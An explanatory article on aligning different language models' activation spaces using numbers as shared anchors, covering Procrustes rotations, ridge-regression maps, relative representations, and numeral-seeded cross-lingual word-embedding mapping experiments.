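# Numbers as anchors for aligning the internal representations of different language models

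## Why two models' activations cannot be compared directly, and what an anchor does

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It represents every word as a vector, a long list of coordinates, and computes its predictions from these vectors. Two models trained separately can answer the same questions about dogs and still have vectors for "dog" with no visible similarity. This makes it hard for researchers to carry a finding from one model to the next, such as which direction in the vectors goes with a given topic or which change to them alters the model's behaviour.

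The usual remedy is to pick some items that both models have vectors for, called anchors, and use the paired vectors to work out how to convert all the others. Most experiments use ordinary words or sentences as anchors. One proposal is to use numbers instead, but it is unclear whether a conversion worked out on numbers would hold for anything else.

### From text to activation space

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, commas or runs of digits. A number token consists only of digits, such as 7 or 512. The model looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, drawing much of what it adds from the surrounding tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. *NinaXander* (2026), an attempt to join two language models into one,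 uses models that each have 32 layers and pass vectors of 4,096 coordinates from one layer to the next.

The vectors at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer, and the vector space they lie in is its activation space. The number of coordinates in each vector is the model's width. It is usually unclear what a single coordinate represents, but vectors for related words tend to point in similar directions. The standard measure of this similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

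### The same arrangement in different coordinates

Suppose two models had a width of only two, so that their vectors fit on a sheet of paper.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| dog | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| car | (−1, −3) | (3, −1) |

Model B's sheet is model A's sheet rotated by 90 degrees. In both, "cat" is 1.4 units from "dog" and 5.7 units from "car", so both contain the same information about which words belong together. But if we compare their coordinates directly, the vector in B closest to A's "cat" is B's "car". The rule "a negative first coordinate means a vehicle" classifies all three words correctly in A and all three incorrectly in B.

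Real networks do this too. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network several times on pictures of handwritten digits. The network was an autoencoder, which compresses each picture into a few coordinates (here two) and rebuilds it from them. Each run produced nearly the same cloud of points, but rotated or flipped differently. The runs differed only in chance factors such as the random starting weights and the order of the data.

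A linear probe, which is a linear rule trained to read a property from one language model's vectors, may not work on another model. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports empathy probes for three models that were each almost perfect in their own model, but agreement across models ranged from −0.06 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none.

Before passing a vector h of width d to a layer, most current models rescale it to a fixed length, in the simplest version by computing √d · h / ‖h‖. Rotating a vector does not change its length, so one can rotate every vector before this step, undo the rotation afterward, and get exactly the same output. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this fact, which holds for any rotation or reflection, to shrink models. As a result, little in training favors one set of axes over another.

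*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) proves that the rescaling step permits rotations, reflections and changes of overall size, but not stretching some axes more than others. The angles between a model's vectors are therefore a real property of the model, unlike its axes. This result covers one model at a time, so it does not show that two separately trained models differ only by a rotation. Theory guarantees only that training on prediction determines the vectors up to an invertible linear map, which may well stretch them. To fill this gap, Murphy and Brostow conjecture that both models learn the same relations because they learn about the same world, but they do not test this.

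The experiments suggest that a rotation often comes close to aligning two models' activations. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a very small open model, and found their axes related by what looked like random rotations. After one rotation fitted on a single batch of activations, a dictionary of features made for one copy worked almost as well on another. Steering vectors, which a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, did worse and came out inverted at this scale. The models in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) had less in common because each was trained on a single language. Even so, a rotation from the English model to the French one led to the right counterpart 98% of the time at one middle layer.

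### Three ways of using an anchor

An anchor is an item that both models represent. A researcher treats its two vectors as counterparts and uses them to relate the two spaces. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) compares a set of anchors to the Rosetta stone. The methods below assume that the counterparts correspond, and none of them can detect when this assumption is false.

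The anchors' vectors in model A form the rows of a table X, and their vectors in model B form the rows of a table Y, in the same order. Researchers usually subtract the average row from each table first, so that both sets of points are centered at zero.

**Orthogonal Procrustes** looks for the rotation or reflection W that best carries X onto Y, meaning the one that makes the summed squared error ‖XW − Y‖² as small as possible. No trial and error is necessary. The recipe, as *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gives it for pairs of translated words, is:

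XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, then W = UVᵀ

XᵀY records how each coordinate of A goes together with each coordinate of B over the anchors. The singular value decomposition splits this table into a rotation U, a set of stretches Σ and another rotation Vᵀ. Leaving out the stretches gives W = UVᵀ. The example on paper needs no centring because both sheets share an origin. With "cat" and "dog" as the anchors, the formula gives the quarter-turn that sends (a, b) to (−b, a). Applying it to A's "car", which was not used in the fit, gives (3, −1), the position of "car" in B.

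The method assumes that distances and angles are the same in the two models. If B's representation is stretched in some directions and squeezed in others relative to A's, no rotation can map one onto the other.

**An affine map fitted by ridge regression** drops that assumption. It converts a vector x into xA + b, where the matrix A may rotate, stretch or shear and b shifts everything by a fixed amount. With X and Y centred, and with x̄ and ȳ as the averages from before centring, the solution is:

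A = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, and b = ȳ − x̄A

*ACCT* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to convert the vectors that one model stores for its attention mechanism into those of another. The number λ sets the penalty on large entries in A, but not on the shift b. Murphy and Brostow point out that as λ grows, A shrinks towards a multiple of XᵀY, the matrix from which Procrustes takes its rotation.

The penalty is there because a free matrix has so many entries. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps without any penalty between five small models. Each map had up to 2,048 × 2,048 entries, about four million, and was fitted on 128 texts. At the models' final layers, these maps picked the right text out of 32 unseen ones 82 to 85% of the time, while rotating all the models into a common space raised this to 91 to 93%. In the middle layers the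 free maps did better, at 56 to 67% against 26 to 40% for the rotations. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because only the rotations used vectors cut down to 100 dimensions. Still, the results fit the expectation that assuming a rotation reduces the data needed where the models' spaces roughly differ by one, but lowers accuracy where they don't.

**Relative representations** involve no map at all. Moschella and colleagues describe each vector x by its cosines to a fixed list of anchors a₁ to aₖ:

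r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

With "cat" and "dog" as anchors again, "car" becomes (−0.60, −0.89) in both model A and model B. Like Procrustes, this method assumes that angles agree between the models. It also needs centred vectors, because shifting all the points changes the cosines. A component trained on B's own vectors cannot use a list of cosines without being retrained on such lists, a practical limitation that Maiorca and colleagues set out to remove.

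Models often differ in width, but there are several ways to use Procrustes anyway. Maiorca and colleagues pad the narrower vectors with zeros. Gabriel and colleagues, who had one model of width 1,536 among four of width 2,048, first reduced each model to its directions of greatest variance. Murphy and Brostow compute a rectangular W, which keeps only the directions that the anchors match up and acts as a rotation on those. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the rectangular version some theoretical support by showing that a matrix of this shape can turn a transformer, the standard design for language models, into a wider one that computes the same function. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the problem when it counts differing widths among the restrictions that make Procrustes "prohibitive" for models of different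 design. Ridge regression needs no adjustment because A can have any shape, and neither does a relative representation, which has one entry per anchor whatever the width.

Maiorca and colleagues tested how well anchors help translate one text model's vectors into another's. They trained classifiers to sort questions by type from one model's vectors, then fed them another model's vectors. Accuracy was 0.87 with the original vectors, 0.20 with the other model's untranslated vectors, 0.79 after a Procrustes rotation and 0.82 after an affine map (fitted by gradual adjustment rather than by ridge regression). They drew their anchors at random from the data and used roughly as many as the vectors had coordinates.

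### The case for numbers

The proposal is to use numbers as the anchors, for instance every number from 0 to 999. A map between the two models is fitted on the vectors for these numbers alone, then used for all other vectors.

Numbers have several advantages as anchors. The same symbols occur in most training corpora, so even two models with little other vocabulary in common have probably both been trained on 7 and 512. Numbers also have more exact meanings than a word like "bank", although 911 and 1984 carry other associations in running text. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) chose them as test concepts because they are well defined across many tasks. In 2017, researchers matched the word vectors of two languages using only numerals as their starting dictionary. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found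 that number embeddings were more alike across eight models than the embeddings of random tokens.

Using numbers as anchors also lets us check the resulting map without relying on human judgment. The number 8 lies between 7 and 9 and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a good map should preserve both facts. Checking remainders alone is not enough, because a map can scramble the numbers and still preserve sums. Suppose we count modulo 7, where 0 follows 6, and a map doubles every number: 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 + 6 = 3, which is still true. This map would pass every test based on such sums, and only a test of order would reveal the error. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes a related problem in a network that learned arithmetic in two invented languages with no symbols in common. Modular addition left the corresponding numbers unaligned, and most of them aligned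 only with an order-sensitive operation. In the proposal, shared symbols pair the numbers from the start, so this result matters more for checking a map than for fitting one.

The proposal combines two lines of research that have so far been separate. In one, researchers fit maps between models using general text or lists of words. Murphy and Brostow, for example, used only alphabetic words of more than three letters, which excludes digits, and they mapped vectors that describe a layer's influence on the output rather than the activations themselves. In the other, researchers study how models represent numbers. Štefánik and colleagues compare these representations across models by correlating the models' tables of similarities, which requires no map. Searches of arXiv and the wider web turned up no experiment that fits a map between two language models on numbers alone, but the searches were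 not exhaustive, and an unpublished or obscure test may exist. For now, the effect of such a map on ordinary words can only be inferred.

### Two doubts

Different tokenizers can split the same number differently. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives the example of "1989", which is one token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. The number has its own embedding in the first model but not in the second, so the table Y has no matching row. Keeping only numbers that are single tokens in both models solves this but shortens the list. If one tokenizer split every number into single digits, the list would contain only 0 to 9.

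The other doubt concerns coverage, which is how much the anchors vary along the directions the map is later used for. In the example of the two sheets of paper, if "cat" is the only anchor, the quarter-turn and a certain reflection both carry A's "cat" exactly onto B's. But the two maps place every point off the line through the origin and "cat" differently. The quarter-turn puts "car" at (3, −1), its correct position, while the reflection puts it at (−1.8, −2.6).

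After centring, the vectors for a thousand numbers span at most 999 directions. In a 4,096-dimensional activation space, the anchors therefore contain no information about at least 3,097 directions, and more if number vectors vary mainly along a few shared patterns. No alignment method can recover this missing information from the anchors. A full Procrustes rotation fills in the missing directions arbitrarily, while the rectangular version drops them. Ridge regression also drops them, so it maps a word that has little in common with numbers close to the average number. In a relative representation, two words whose vectors have equal length and differ only in those directions get identical lists of cosines.

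A map fitted on numbers could still work quite well on words if the vectors for words lie largely within the directions that numbers span, or if the two models differ in a way simple enough to infer from a small sample of directions. Good results on numbers left out of the fitting would not show that the map works on words, because those numbers probably vary along much the same directions as the anchors.

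## Numerals as the only dictionary between two languages

The closest precedent for the proposal comes from word translation. In the 2010s, researchers represented each word with a single vector, whatever sentence it appeared in. Programs such as word2vec learned these vectors from raw text by predicting words from their neighbours. Running such a program separately on English and Italian produced two spaces with similar arrangements but unrelated coordinates, like the two sheets of paper in the earlier example. With a dictionary of a few thousand word pairs as anchors, researchers could fit a map between the two spaces and use it to translate words missing from the dictionary.

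Many pairs of languages have no such dictionary. In *Learning bilingual word embeddings with (almost) no bilingual data*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2017) therefore looked for the smallest amount of bilingual information that would still work. One option they tried was a list of numerals, meaning words made up only of digits. English and Italian texts both contain "3" and "1992", so a program can find the numerals that appear in both vocabularies and pair each with itself (3–3, 1992–1992), without anyone having to know either language.

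Each language's vocabulary was its 200,000 most frequent words, each with a vector of 300 coordinates. The English vectors came from 2.8 billion words of text and the Italian ones from 1.6 billion. English shared 2,772 numerals with Italian, 2,148 with German and 2,345 with Finnish. Each numeral was a whole word with its own vector, so there was no problem of tokenizers splitting numbers differently.

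They tested a map by applying it to English words with known translations (1,500 of them for Italian), spread evenly from common to rare. A translation counted as correct if the closest vector in the other language belonged to the dictionary's translation. A random guess would be right about once in 200,000 tries.

### The algorithm

Let X be the table of all English vectors, one per row, and Z the same for Italian. A third table, D, has a 1 in row i and column j if English word i is paired with Italian word j, and a 0 otherwise. At the start, D contains 2,772 ones, all for numerals.

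1. **Normalise.** Scale every vector to length 1, then subtract the average vector of its language.
2. **Fit a map.** Apply orthogonal Procrustes to the current partners. The formula for W is the one given earlier, with XᵀDZ in place of XᵀY, because D now selects the anchors from the full tables.
3. **Build a new dictionary.** Apply W to all 200,000 English vectors and pair each word with the Italian word whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. These pairs replace the old D entirely, so the numerals lose their special status after the first round.
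4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the average dot product between partners improves by less than 0.000001 in a round.

This usually took fewer than 100 rounds, at five minutes each on a modest desktop computer. Earlier methods ran steps 2 and 3 only once. Artetxe and colleagues repeated them in a loop, which they call self-learning because each round trains on the output of the previous one.

### One fit compared with many

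They compared the loop with four earlier methods that fit the map only once. One allowed any linear map. The other three allowed only rotations and reflections, and differed in how they prepared the vectors. The table gives the percentage of English test words that each method translated correctly into each language when it started from 5,000 word pairs, 25 word pairs or the numerals.

| Method | 5,000 pairs: Italian | German | Finnish | 25 pairs: Italian | German | Finnish | Numerals: Italian | German | Finnish |
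|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fit, any linear map | 34.93 | 35.00 | 25.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| One fit, rotation | 36.73 | 40.80 | 28.16 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| One fit, rotation, equal lengths | 36.87 | 41.27 | 28.23 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| One fit, rotation, equal lengths, centred | 39.27 | 41.87 | 30.62 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
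| Self-learning | 39.67 | 40.87 | 28.72 | 37.27 | 39.60 | 28.16 | 39.40 | 40.27 | 26.47 |

A single fit to 5,000 word pairs translated 35 to 39% of the Italian test words, but no single fit to numerals reached 1% in any language. The best Italian result with numerals was 0.40%, or about six of 1,500 words. This is about 800 times better than guessing, so the numerals do contain some information about the other words, but far too little to be useful.

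Self-learning from the same numerals reached 39.40% for Italian, 40.27% for German and 26.47% for Finnish. The fourth row of the table uses the same fitting method as the loop's first round, so comparing it with the last row isolates the effect of repetition. With numerals, repetition raised the Italian score by 39 points. With 5,000 word pairs, it raised the Italian score by 0.4 points but lowered the German score by 1.0 and the Finnish score by 1.9.

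These percentages probably understate how good the better maps are, because when Artetxe and colleagues checked a sample of the errors by hand, about a third were acceptable translations, such as another form of the same verb. They also tested whether the similarities between English and foreign words matched human ratings. On one test set, self-learning from numerals had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.628 for Italian and 0.604 for German, while the best earlier method reached 0.627 and 0.597 with 5,000 word pairs.

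### Why one fit on numerals fails

Artetxe and colleagues report that the single fits failed but don't explain why. The explanation below is an inference from how Procrustes works, and nobody seems to have checked it on their vectors.

A shortage of pairs does not fully explain the failure. Three hundred anchors in independent directions are enough to determine a rotation in 300 dimensions, and there were more than nine times as many numerals. Ordinary words also do much better in similar numbers. In *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) fitted single rotations to translate from each of 15 languages into the other 14. On a scale where 1 means that the right translation always ranks first, the average score was 0.201 with 5,000 word pairs and 0.071 with 1,000, so a fifth of the pairs kept about a third of the score. In the Italian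 experiment, there were more than half as many numerals as word pairs, but the numerals gave only about a hundredth of the accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the languages differ and Vulić and colleagues' scale gives partial credit for near misses, but the gap seems too large for the number of pairs to explain.

A single rotation fitted on 25 word pairs got about one Italian test word right, and one fitted on 2,772 numerals got about six. Using over a hundred times as many anchors made very little difference, as we'd expect if most of the numerals vary along the same few directions.

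Suppose that the anchors' vectors span only r of the d dimensions of the space. Let Q be any rotation that leaves those r dimensions unchanged and rotates the remaining d − r among themselves. Then xQ = x for every anchor x, so applying Q and then the fitted map W sends each anchor to the same place as W alone. The combined map QW therefore fits the anchors as well as W does, but it may send other words to different places.

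The exact condition for a best fit leads to the same conclusion. Let X and Y now contain only the anchors' vectors. According to a lemma in *Implicit Regularization in Nonconvex Statistical Estimation* (2017), W is a best fit if and only if the matrix WᵀXᵀY is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Replacing W with QW gives

(QW)ᵀXᵀY = Wᵀ(XQ)ᵀY = WᵀXᵀY,

so the condition still holds. The number of angles left undetermined is (d − r)(d − r − 1)/2. If the numerals spanned 20 of the 300 dimensions, a figure chosen purely for illustration, 39,060 of the rotation's 44,850 angles would be undetermined.

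### An example in four dimensions

Suppose English and Italian word vectors have four coordinates and the anchors are the digits 0 to 9. The English digits vary only in the first two coordinates, where they lie on a circle. Digit n has the vector (cos 36n°, sin 36n°, 0, 0).

Let the true map from English to Italian be a quarter-turn in the first two coordinates and another quarter-turn in the last two. It sends (a, b, c, d) to (−b, a, −d, c). Two ordinary words then have these vectors:

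| Meaning | English vector | Italian vector |
|---|---|---|
| rain / *pioggia* | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| bread / *pane* | (0.6, 0, 0, −0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) |

Fitting on the ten digits gives the matrix

XᵀY =
| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix has singular values 5, 5, 0 and 0. Its upper left corner correctly determines the first quarter-turn, but the zeros leave the second undetermined. If the computer happens to leave the last two coordinates unchanged, "rain" lands at (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), the exact position of *pane* ("bread"). Every digit still lands exactly on its Italian counterpart, as would any other number on the same circle.

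Real vectors are noisy, and 2,772 numerals probably vary at least a little in all 300 dimensions. We can imitate this by also placing the English digits on a circle of radius 0.05 in the last two coordinates, so that digit n has 0.05 cos 72n° and 0.05 sin 72n° as its third and fourth coordinates. The anchors now span all four dimensions, so with perfect data Procrustes would recover the whole map.

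But suppose each coordinate of the Italian vectors contains a random error of about 0.1. In the part of XᵀY that determines the first quarter-turn, the digits contribute entries of size 5 and the errors typically contribute about 0.22, so the fitted angle is correct to within a few degrees. In the part that determines the second quarter-turn, the digits contribute 0.0125 and the errors typically about 0.011. The errors are nearly as large as the digits' contribution there, so the fitted angle can easily be wrong by tens of degrees.

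The ten digits used as anchors span 4 dimensions, so their rank is 4. Their effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions in which they vary substantially, is 2.01 by one common formula, (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴, where the σᵢ are the singular values of X. Coverage depends much more on the effective rank than on the rank.

*Nonconvex Matrix Factorization is Geodesically Convex* (2022) gives a general upper limit on how fast the best rotation can change when the vectors change slightly. The limit grows as √(σ_r² + σ_{r−1}²) shrinks, where σ_r and σ_{r−1} are the two smallest singular values of the anchors' table. Two values appear because a rotation turns one direction towards another, and the turn that adds the least error is between the two directions in which the anchors vary least. For the ten digits with the tiny circle, the square root is 0.16. With only the large circle in a two-dimensional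 space, it would be 3.2, making the rotation about 20 times less sensitive.

More anchors of the same kind help because the signal grows in proportion to the number of anchors, while independent errors grow only with its square root. In the four-dimensional example, a few hundred numerals would bring the second angle to within several degrees of its true value. But a 300-dimensional space has far more angles to estimate, and the errors may not be independent. For instance, English and Italian texts discuss different events when they mention 1992, and they may differ in a similar way for 1991 and 1993. Averaging over many years would not remove such a shared difference.

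### Another possible cause

Poor coverage may not be the only reason for the failure. In *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, Nakashole and Flauger (2018) fitted separate linear maps in different neighbourhoods of the word space. How much the maps differed was closely correlated with the distance between the neighbourhoods. If numerals form a remote cluster, the best map for them may be a bad one for other words, even if the numerals completely determine that map.

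This could well have lowered the accuracy of the numeral fits, but it is less convincing as the whole explanation. One rotation fitted on 5,000 ordinary word pairs worked for 39% of the Italian test words, many of them far apart in meaning. A single rotation could therefore work reasonably well across the whole vocabulary, yet a fit on numerals was far less accurate.

Artetxe and colleagues do not report two measurements that would help separate the explanations. The singular values of the numeral vectors would show how many directions they cover. Translating held-out numerals would show whether the map was correct in the region where numerals lie. If it failed there, noise or poor matches between the numerals would be the more likely cause.

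### Why repeating the fit worked

After the first round, the dictionary was almost entirely wrong. If the 0.40% accuracy on the test words held for the whole vocabulary, about 800 of the 200,000 English words would be paired with the right Italian word. It is surprising that fitting a map on such a dictionary would lead to a better one.

A plausible reason is that the correct pairs all support the same rotation, while the wrong pairs support many different ones and partly cancel out. The correct pairs also include words other than numerals. The first of these may be words that often occur near numbers, such as months or units of measurement. They vary in directions that numerals barely cover, so the next fit determines more of the rotation and matches more words correctly. Wrong pairs with similar meanings could help too, since pairing a car brand with a different car brand still gives roughly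 the right direction. This account is an inference, because Artetxe and colleagues do not describe the translations from the early rounds.

They do show what the loop as a whole is trying to maximise:

Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢW) · zⱼ, where W is a rotation or reflection.

The score adds up how close each translated English vector is to its nearest Italian vector. Step 2 of the algorithm increases the total closeness of the current partners or leaves it unchanged. Step 3 gives each English word a closer partner if there is one. Neither step can lower the score, so the loop must settle at a local maximum, where neither step can raise it further.

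The formula doesn't contain a dictionary, so the numerals only determine where the search begins. After that, the arrangement of the two vocabularies, with 200,000 words in only 300 dimensions, determines the rotation. The numerals are still necessary because the search can stop at a local maximum that gives a very bad map. When Artetxe and colleagues started the loop from a random dictionary, the score stopped improving at a low level and the translation accuracy was 0%.

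Good starting points, by contrast, led to similar maps. Self-learning gave the same translation for 76% of the Italian test words whether it started from numerals or from 5,000 word pairs. Both versions were right on 37% of the words, and exactly one was right on 5.07%. Five different lists of 25 word pairs led to an average accuracy of 38.15%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

The 39.40% is therefore mainly evidence that English and Italian vocabularies are arranged similarly, and only weak evidence of how much numerals alone can determine. The 0.40% is the relevant precedent for a map between two language models that is fitted once on numbers. Neither figure should be applied directly to language models, since activations differ from fixed word vectors and two models trained on the same language may have more in common than English and Italian do. Researchers could also add a self-learning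 loop to the proposal, but two language models can read the same text, which already supplies as many paired inputs as needed.

Repetition is most useful when the initial dictionary is weak. In experiments by Vulić and colleagues, the best version of the loop beat a comparable single fit in all 210 translation directions when it started from 500 or 1,000 word pairs. With 5,000 pairs, it did so in only 164. *IsoVec* (Marchisio, Verma and colleagues, 2022) used full training dictionaries for Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil, and its baseline maps were slightly better without the loop for all three languages. For Bengali, accuracy was 13.1% with a single fit and 12.2% with the loop.

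### Later tests of numerals and other starting dictionaries

In 2017, Artetxe and colleagues expected numerals to work for almost any pair of languages because Chinese and Russian texts also use Arabic digits. But in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (2018), Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre objected that relying on shared numerals, like relying on shared words, requires strong assumptions about writing systems, and they proposed a way to start the mapping without any shared symbols.

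The method assumes that a word and its translation have similar relationships with the rest of their vocabularies. For each word, it lists the word's similarities to the other words in its language and sorts them from highest to lowest. The lists for English "two" and Italian *due* are more alike than those for "two" and *cane*, the Italian word for dog. Pairing words with similar lists gives a first dictionary.

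This dictionary was only 0.52% correct for English and Italian, and the original loop could not improve it. The same loop had succeeded when started from numerals, even though they gave an accuracy of only 0.40% after one fit. The two percentages may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that the accuracy of a starting point doesn't alone determine whether the loop will succeed. This may be because numerals determine a few directions well, while matching sorted lists gives weak and unreliable information about many.

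Artetxe and colleagues therefore made the loop more robust. The new version randomly ignores some possible pairs in each round, so that it can move away from a bad solution. It also builds the dictionary from only the 20,000 most frequent words, matches words in both directions and penalises words that are close to too many others. Without any dictionary, even one of numerals, it reached an average of 48.13% for Italian, 48.19% for German and 32.63% for Finnish. Starting this version from shared numerals gave similar results, while a random start still gave almost 0%.

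Starting with nothing worked less well for more distant languages. Vulić and colleagues applied the improved method in 210 translation directions, and it failed almost completely in 87 of them, including all 14 from Korean and all 14 from Thai. The best version of the loop never failed when it started with 500 or 1,000 known word pairs. From Bulgarian to Basque, for example, 500 pairs raised the score from 0.005 to 0.245. These pairs were ordinary translated words, so the experiment supports having some anchors but doesn't show that numerals would be enough.

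In *Beyond Offline Mapping* (2020), Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues came closest to repeating the numeral experiment. They kept the English vectors fixed and trained the other language's vectors to match them, rather than fitting a map between two finished spaces. The training normally compares a word with the words around it, but whenever a surrounding word was in the starting dictionary, they used the fixed vector of its English translation.

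They tried this with six languages, translating to and from English. The average accuracy depended heavily on the starting dictionary and on repetition:

| Starting dictionary | Trained once | With self-learning | With self-learning and restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 2.6% | 53.9% | 61.0% |
| Identically spelled words, including numerals | 53.9% | 66.9% | 67.3% |

A restart keeps only the latest dictionary and trains new vectors from scratch. As in 2017, numerals gave a very weak result at first, and repetition improved it greatly. But comparing the two rows is not a clean test of coverage, because the lists of identical words were much longer. The German list had about 44,800 identical words, of which 1,400 were numerals.

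The remaining gap in the last column comes mostly from Chinese. When the initial dictionary contained only numerals, final accuracy was 1.4% from Chinese to English and 4.9% from English to Chinese. Ormazabal and colleagues attribute this to there being only 244 shared numerals. Russian, with about 1,100 shared numerals, did well despite its different alphabet. English-to-Russian accuracy was 51.4% with numerals and 51.6% with all identical words.

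In *Learning Cross-lingual Word Embeddings from Twitter via Distant Supervision*, Camacho-Collados, Doval and colleagues (2019) compared numerals with emoji, which occur in tweets in many languages. They note that emoji cover subjects such as medicine, sport, business and geography, which could be an advantage over numerals. By the coverage argument, a list of emoji should determine more of the rotation than an equally long list of numbers.

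The results hardly differed, however. For English and Spanish, the self-learning loop translated 7.6% of the test words correctly with numerals, 7.8% with emoji and 8.1% with shared words. For German, the figures were 2.7%, 3.1% and 2.8%. From English to Persian, almost no words were translated correctly, with scores of 0.0%, 0.5% and 0.3%. Persian has its own digits, which may have made the list of shared numerals less useful, but this can't explain the poor results with emoji.

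The small differences are weak evidence against the coverage argument. If the loop tends to reach the same map from any adequate starting dictionary, most of the difference between dictionaries will not show up in the results. A better test would be to fit a map once, without the loop, on each of three equally long lists of numerals, emoji and ordinary words, but Camacho-Collados and colleagues did not report one.

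## Describing each vector by its similarity to shared anchors

A full rotation must map every direction in the space, so fitting one to numerals alone left much of it undetermined. Relative representations, the lists of cosines introduced earlier, don't require fitting a rotation. This removes the arbitrary part of the result, but the lists still omit anything about a vector that doesn't affect its cosines with the anchors.

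### Angles that survive retraining

The method goes back to Moschella and colleagues, who noticed in 2022 that retraining a network changed the coordinates of its vectors but hardly changed the angles between them. They tested this on two sets of English word vectors, one from word2vec and one from a similar program, FastText, each trained on different text. They picked 300 random words as anchors, matching the number of coordinates in each vector, and compared about 20,000 words that occurred in both sets.

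In the original coordinates, a word's two vectors had an average cosine of 0.01, so they were unrelated. Replacing each vector with a list of its cosines with the shared anchors raised the average to 0.86. A word's closest match in the other set was then nearly always the same word, with scores of 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, where 1 means always.

### Joining one model's encoder to another's decoder

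They then used the lists to combine parts of different networks. An encoder turns an input into a vector, and a decoder turns the vector into an output, such as a rebuilt picture or a predicted rating. They trained each decoder on one encoder's lists of cosines, then gave it another encoder's lists without further training. They called this zero-shot stitching.

When small image autoencoders used ordinary vectors, the average squared error was 1.6 if the encoder and decoder came from the same run and 101 if they came from different runs. When they used lists of cosines instead, the errors were 2.8 and 8.2, respectively.

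The text experiments used four ready-made encoders: ELECTRA, RoBERTa and two versions of BERT. The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Ordinary vectors, same encoder | Ordinary vectors, other encoder | Cosines, same encoder | Cosines, other encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
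| Category of a DBpedia entry | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
| Product review, good or bad | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 | 72.4 |
| Product review, number of stars | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |

Using the lists lowers scores by a few points even without stitching, so they lose some information. How well they transfer also varies. Scores for stitched DBpedia classifiers had a standard deviation of 21 points, so some did far worse than average.

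The experiment with reviews in several languages is the most encouraging for using numbers as anchors. A classifier trained on English reviews scored 43.7% on Spanish ones with ordinary vectors, 82.8% with translated reviews as anchors, and 78.5% with 768 translated Wikipedia sentences as anchors. Switching from translated reviews to Wikipedia sentences lowered the French score from 78.5% to 70.4% and barely changed the Japanese one. Anchors therefore don't have to resemble the texts they are used on. But Wikipedia sentences cover a much wider range of subjects than numbers do.

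### Which anchors, and how many

Moschella and colleagues point out that a single anchor, or the same anchor repeated, makes the lists collapse. They compared four ways of choosing anchor words for the word vectors: at random, as far apart as possible, near the centres of clusters, and from frequent words after skipping the 400 most frequent. They expected the anchors that covered the space best to do best. Words picked far apart did lead in matching, but the differences were small.

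This doesn't tell us much about numbers, because all four lists contained hundreds of words with varied meanings. The researchers asked whether a list of only stopwords (words such as "the" and "of") would be worse than a diverse one, which is close to the question about numbers, but they left it for later work.

The number of anchors mattered more. With a ready-made image encoder, accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors. In the image experiments, the RexNet encoder had more coordinates than there were anchors. The classifier trained on RexNet's lists scored 80% with those lists but only 53 to 60% with lists from other encoders, the largest drop in the comparison.

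### From the list back to a full vector

A finished language model cannot use lists of cosines, because its layers expect ordinary vectors. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, solved this by running the procedure backwards with the other model's anchors. Let A_X and A_Y be the tables of anchor vectors in the two models, all centred and scaled to length 1. The two steps are:

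r = xA_Xᵀ, then y = r(A_Yᵀ)⁻¹

The first step turns x, also centred and scaled, into a list of cosines. The second looks for the vector in the other model that has the same list. If A_Y has no exact inverse, a pseudo-inverse is used instead. Each step needs the anchors of only one model, so nobody needs access to both models at once. The length of x is lost, but Maiorca and colleagues argue that many classifiers give nearly the same answer when a vector's length changes.

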